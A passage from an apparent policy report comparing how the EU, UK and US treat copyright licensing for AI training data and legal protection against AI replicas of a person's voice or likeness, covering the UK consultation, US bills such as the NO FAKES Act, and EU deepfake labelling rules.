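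That freedom is worth more to Google than to a small publisher. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in the *Like Company* opinion, 18 of them without a source. It objects that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain, which is the opinion's central assumption. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) urges the Court to be cautious, warning that a rash ruling could push Europe into a licensing economy without settling creators' consent or how the revenue is shared.

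### The UK: a proposal and its withdrawal

The UK government proposed something similar to the European model. Its consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and offered four options, of which the government preferred option 3, a copyright exception with an opt-out and transparency measures.

A December 2025 progress statement gave the share of online respondents who backed each option. The UK government's later impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the likely effects.

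| Option | Support | Likely effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law alone | 7% | Licensing grows from an early stage; the UK remains a difficult place to train general-purpose models |
| 1. Require a licence in all cases, including for imported models | 88% | Owners may earn more; some foreign developers may delay their models or leave |
| 2. Broad exception, no opt-out | 0.5% | Best for AI companies; weaker incentive to invest in creative work |
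| 3. Broad exception with opt-out | 3% | Uncertain for creators; better for AI companies than today, but worse than option 2 |

Of the 11,520 responses, 10,110 came through the online form, and only about 300 of those supported the government's preferred option. Respondents chose to take part, and many copied or adapted template letters. The results are therefore good evidence of how well creators organised, but they don't reliably measure public opinion.

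Creators organised well. On the last day of the consultation, newspapers ran matching "Make It Fair" covers, and more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios. Its track titles formed a message urging the government not to legalise music theft.

The dispute then moved to the House of Lords, which was considering a government data bill that had little to do with copyright. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, proposed amendments to make AI companies obey UK copyright law and disclose the works they used. The Lords backed a disclosure amendment by 272 votes to 125 in May 2025. The House of Commons removed it, and the bill went back and forth as the Lords voted for new versions, until they gave way in June.

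The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains no disclosure duty for developers, but it required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. The government published both on 18 March 2026, at the deadline.

### The arguments for and against an exception

Developers argue that training needs billions of works, that many of the owners are impossible to trace, and that no company could negotiate with all of them. The government's impact assessment quotes developers as saying it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted materials. Developers also point out that a model mostly learns patterns from a work, and that an exception for training would still let owners sue over outputs that copy their works.

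Developers' best argument against the UK's present law is that they can still use British works by training in the US, which leaves British authors unpaid and the UK without the investment. The UK government is not aware of any frontier model training in UK data centres. Developers add that the law may hold back smaller companies that adapt existing models, and universities and businesses that want to use AI.

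Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, adds that countries with restrictive rules may end up with models that handle their language and culture poorly. He argues that no rule can make both developers and data owners better off, because easier access to data reduces the owners' direct benefits. He prefers the EU's opt-out to a requirement to license everything, provided that rights reservations are standardised. Meta funded the work, but Biga is more candid about the trade-off than most people who call for "balance".

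Creators reply that an exception would make them supply a competitor with raw material for free. Copyright normally requires the person who wants to copy a work to get permission. An opt-out would instead require owners to object, though they may never have heard of robots.txt. They would have to mark every copy, including those on websites they do not control, and their objections would often come too late. In one survey of artists cited in the impact assessment, 63% were unsure whether a developer had trained on their work.

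Opting out takes time and can lose owners money. The UK government acknowledges that some crawlers ignore the existing standards, and that owners cannot always block training without also removing their work from search results. Creators also fear that an exception would undercut the new licensing market, because developers would have little reason to buy licences for work they could use without one. They doubt that weaker copyright would bring much AI training to the UK, and the government's own evidence gives them some support.

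Some AI companies also disliked option 3. They thought it was stricter than the rules in competing countries, and would therefore annoy creators without attracting developers.

In its March report, the UK government said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. It cited strong opposition, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in AI and in foreign law. It did not commit to licensing in all cases either, and proposed not to intervene in the licensing market for now.

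The impact assessment puts no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and does not name a preferred one. Neither of its large figures measures what an exception would gain or cost. The £55–140 billion that AI might add to the economy in 2030 is an estimate for AI adoption in general and does not isolate the effect of copyright. The creative industries' £146 billion includes £62 billion from software and computer services, a category that covers many AI developers.

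UK law on training has not changed since March. The government is commissioning research on licensing and watching developments abroad, where an American appeal court has rejected one fair use defence and Szpunar has endorsed the European exception. I don't expect either development to change the minds of British copyright owners or developers.

### The US: many remarks, few bills

IP Subcommittee members have discussed licensing more than they have legislated for it. Hirono and Coons raised licensing and opt-outs at the 2023 hearing, but the disclosure bills sponsored by subcommittee members, TRAIN and CLEAR, would not require developers to ask permission or pay. Blackburn went further in March 2026 with a discussion draft on AI, not yet a bill, that would put unauthorised training outside fair use.

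The main Senate bill to require consent is the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, S. 2367. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in July 2025, days after Hawley's hearing on piracy. Neither senator sits on the subcommittee. The bill would let individuals sue a company that uses their personal data or their copyrighted work, whether or not the copyright is registered, without their express prior consent, including for AI training. A successful claimant could recover the greatest of actual damages, three times the company's profits from the use, or $1,000, and possibly punitive damages as well.

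The bill would create a new kind of claim instead of amending copyright law, so it is unclear whether a developer could use fair use as a defense. But the bill is written for individuals, so it would be more useful to a novelist than to a publishing company. Like the subcommittee members' bills, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law first.

Other proposals would make licensing easier without making it compulsory. Competing copyright owners who agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law. The Protect Working Musicians Act, a 2023 House bill that lapsed, would have let small music creators negotiate jointly with AI developers. In March 2026, the White House suggested extending similar antitrust protection to copyright owners generally.

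The Copyright Office was also cautious in its 2025 report on training. It wanted the licensing market to develop without government intervention, and suggested extended collective licensing if the market failed in particular areas. Such licensing lets one body license the works of all owners in a class, including those who never joined it, except owners who opt out.

The Justice Department's brief of 1 September 2026 would leave owners with much less bargaining power if the court accepted its arguments. The department filed it in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, but it does not bind Judge Sidney Stein. The department argued that training is highly transformative and that the court should judge it separately from any infringing output. Sag explains this position, with general approval, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. The department also called Judge Chhabria's theory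 of market harm from a flood of competing books "deeply flawed", according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

The US Department of Justice told the court that requiring paid licences would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. That position is compatible with the White House's interest in collective negotiation only if developers remain free not to pay. Developers might still buy access to private archives or unusually clean data, but the walking-guide publisher's sample chapters are neither private nor unusually clean.

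### Who bears the cost of acting

| Rule | Who must act first | Owner's costs | Developer's costs | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair use (US, in force) | Owner, by suing | Finding evidence and paying for a lawsuit | Legal defence and the risk of large damages | Developer trains without paying |
| Opt-out (EU, in force; UK, dropped as preferred option) | Owner, by objecting | Marking works and checking compliance | Detecting opt-outs and removing works | Developer trains without paying |
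| Licence first (UK for commercial training there, in force; US under S. 2367, proposed) | Developer, by asking | Negotiating and enforcing | Tracing owners, negotiating and paying | Developer leaves the work out or trains abroad |

A large record company has the money to act under any of these rules. The default matters most to people who will never sue, edit a robots.txt file or negotiate a licence, and they are probably most copyright owners. Rules that require developers to get a licence first protect these owners best in principle, but a work that nobody licenses earns them nothing.

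Those rules are also hardest on small developers. Most of the licensing deals known to the UK government are between large owners and large AI companies, and a start-up cannot easily make similar deals. A collective licence could reduce costs for both owners and developers, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the money among millions of works, few of which make a measurable difference to a model.

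## Who controls an AI copy of a person's voice or face?

Suppose a fan writes a new song, has an AI program sing it in the voice of a famous living singer, and posts it on a video platform under a false name. Copyright gives the singer little help. It protects songs and recordings, but the fan wrote this song, and the track need not contain any part of the singer's recordings. US copyright law expressly allows people to imitate the sound of a recording. The singer or her record label might complain that the program was trained on her records, but that complaint belongs to the dispute over training, and the likely defendant is the developer, not the fan.

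In 2023, the song "Heart on My Sleeve" used cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026), in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. Universal's clearest copyright complaint was that the track included a producer's spoken tag sampled from a real recording, which an imitator could have left out.

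In July 2024, the Copyright Office recommended a new federal right over AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness, because state laws vary widely and some protect only people whose identity has commercial value. It said the right should cover everyone and apply to distributing a replica, but not to making one in private. It also said people should be able to license the right but not sell it, and it advised against protecting artistic style.

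### What the NO FAKES Act would give the singer

The NO FAKES Act, S. 4591, follows much of this advice but is not law. The version that the Judiciary Committee approved in June, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or appearance. The person must either never have given the performance or have given one whose fundamental character has been materially altered. The definition excludes remixes and samples that the copyright holder has authorised. It would cover the fan's song, but not a human impressionist's performance of it.

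Every individual would have the right to authorise such replicas, within limits:

- **During life**, she could license the right but not sell it, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A licence could last up to 10 years. She would have to sign it herself, and it would have to describe the intended uses reasonably specifically.
- **For a child**, a licence could last up to 5 years, would end at 18 and would need a court's approval.
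- **After death**, her heirs would hold the right for 10 years. They could renew it for 5 years at a time if they had made active public use of her voice or likeness in the previous two years. It would end 70 years after her death at the latest.

The committee added that having a recording on sale counts as active use. The heirs of almost any successful singer could therefore keep renewing the right until the 70 years ran out, as long as they filed the paperwork.

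Complete Music Update (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thinks the limits on licences are too weak to protect performers from studios and labels. The EFF has a point, because the limits do not apply to licences under union agreements that address digital replicas, and a company could keep using a replica on the licence's terms after the licence expired. A new singer with no bargaining power could sign away the rights to an AI copy of her voice for ten years in her first contract, although without the bill a company might ask for those rights forever.

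### Who would be liable

The fan would be liable for making the song public if he knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the singer had not authorised it. He would owe her either $5,000 or her actual losses plus his profits, whichever was greater. A court could add punitive damages for wilful conduct.

The company that makes the software would be liable only if its product was primarily designed to replicate specific people without permission, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. The maker of a general-purpose music generator would probably not be liable. This may help explain why OpenAI endorses the bill while arguing in court that it does not have to pay for training data. The head of the National Music Publishers' Association, which also endorses the bill, said more was needed, including protection against unlicensed training.

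The platform would be liable only after a notice or court order, unless it had wilfully avoided receiving one. The procedure resembles the one for pirated music:

1. The singer or her label sends a notice that identifies the song and states a good-faith belief that it is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies.
2. The platform removes the song as soon as is feasible. It also removes later uploads that match the song's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a specific piece of material. An edited version might need a new notice.
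3. The fan can send a counter-notice, explaining under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake. He must give his address and sign in front of a notary.
4. The platform may restore the song after at least 14 days, unless the singer or label sues.

She could get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify the fan if he stayed anonymous. The TRAIN Act would let authors get training records in a similar way.

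A platform that followed these steps would owe nothing. One that had made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $5,000 for every copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. A song could reach that maximum after 150 streams. Section 230, which shields American platforms from most claims over what users post, would not protect them because it excludes intellectual property law, and the bill would count as intellectual property law under its own terms.

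### From a discussion draft to the Senate floor

Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Tillis published a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023. They introduced bills in 2024 and 2025, neither of which passed, and a revised version on 20 May 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* identifies the counter-notice as the most significant change, because earlier versions gave users no formal way to contest a removal.

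The sponsors have never wanted to ban replicas outright. At a May 2025 hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*, Klobuchar praised the country singer Randy Travis, who has used AI to release new music since a stroke damaged his voice.

The full Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, calls the vote unanimous, but a voice vote does not record how each senator voted. Eight of the IP Subcommittee's eleven members sponsor the bill. Two of the other three, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, raised concerns in committee, as did Alex Padilla and Ted Cruz.

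On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but lets any senator object. Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he asked whether the bill might apply to satire from sites like The Onion, or to the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Coons replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

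The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse on 3 January with the other pending bills. Cruz has already sponsored one deepfake law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, it makes publishing non-consensual intimate images a crime, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Because it covers only intimate images, it would not apply to the fan's song.

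### Would platforms remove too much?

As written, the bill excludes satire and parody, which addresses Cruz's question about The Onion. It also excludes criticism, commentary and scholarship, as well as news and sports coverage in which the replica is relevant. Documentaries and biographical films may use replicas unless they give the false impression that the person took part. The exclusions do not apply to sexually explicit replicas. Nonprofit libraries are exempt from liability, as are accredited nonprofit educational institutions acting without a commercial purpose.

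But a platform would have to decide whether these exclusions apply long before a court did. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful content (*AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). This seems right, because keeping up an unlawful video could be very expensive, while the bill sets no penalty for removing a lawful one. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. The bill does not give the same protection to a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a replica is parody.

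The counter-notice only partly fixes this. NO FAKES would require it to be notarized, which existing copyright law does not. Under existing law, if nobody sues, a platform must restore the material to be fully protected from its own user's claims, but under NO FAKES restoring it would be optional. Donaldson writes that the content "is restored" if no lawsuit follows within 14 days, but in the bill this applies only to a platform that "opts" to restore it. An anonymous satirist would also have to reveal an address to the person he had mocked. The bill does better at deterring false complaints, because anyone who knowingly misrepresents a claim, or does not consider the exclusions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000.

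EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) objects to the whole approach, calling the bill another layer of internet censorship that would create a property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style". The reference to style is an exaggeration, as the bill covers only voice and visual likeness. The committee narrowed the bill slightly in June, so that someone whose replica resembles a real person purely by coincidence would not be liable if that person lacked public recognition or the voice or likeness had no commercial value. Padilla thought the bill had improved substantially, but still wanted obligations better suited to streaming services, game developers and smaller platforms.

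NetChoice also complains, correctly, that the bill would not create a uniform national standard. The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but would leave in place laws that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects voices from AI imitation, would remain in force. So would state laws of any date on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

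### The EU: a label, but no general veto

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles a real person, object, place or event, and that would falsely appear authentic. The maker of an evidently creative or satirical work must still disclose this, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

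The fan could probably comply with Article 50 by writing "AI-generated vocals" beside the song, and if he posted it purely as a hobby, he might have no duty at all. Article 50 does not require the singer's consent. Breaches can bring fines, but she would not receive the money. Under NO FAKES, by contrast, a label would be no defence.

The singer has to rely on national law for a right to forbid the song. German courts protect a person's voice as part of a general right of personality. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, for using an AI imitation of his voice in two videos.

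Denmark's government proposed a more specific right in 2025. Its draft would amend the copyright act to stop people from publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's voice or appearance without consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The government missed its planned start date of 31 March 2026, and it is unclear whether parliament has passed a version since.

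### The UK: was anyone misled?

The UK has no general right of personality. Performers have rights over recordings of their performances, but these do not cover imitations. The singer's best claim would probably be passing off. She would have to show that she has goodwill, that the fan misrepresented the song as hers or as endorsed by her, and that this caused damage. Rihanna won such a case against Topshop in 2013, and again on appeal in 2015, because buyers were likely to think she had approved a T-shirt with her photograph on it.

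A clear AI label could defeat a passing off claim, even if the song drew listeners away from the singer's real work. Passing off is also little help to people who are not famous, since they rarely have the necessary goodwill. Data protection or defamation law may help some of them, but neither was designed to deal with AI copies of a voice or face.

In its March 2026 report, the UK government promised to consult on digital replicas in summer 2026. It is unclear whether the consultation opened on schedule. Even if it did, it would not give the singer a right to sue.

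### What the singer could demand

| Place | Today | Under the pending proposals |
|---|---|---|
| US | Damages or an injunction under state law, with strong protection in Tennessee | Removal of the song and matching uploads, the fan's identity, and at least $5,000 from him |
| EU | An AI label if the fan acted professionally; removal and compensation where national law protects voices, as in Germany | In Denmark, removal and compensation under a specific right against imitations |
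| UK | Damages or an injunction if listeners would think that she made or endorsed the song | Nothing definite |

NO FAKES is not limited to Americans, so a British singer could apparently use it against a song on an American platform. For now, her quickest remedy in the US, the EU or the UK is probably the platform's complaints process. YouTube, for example, lets people request the removal of AI-generated content that imitates their voice or face. But YouTube decides which requests to grant, and it can change the policy at any time.
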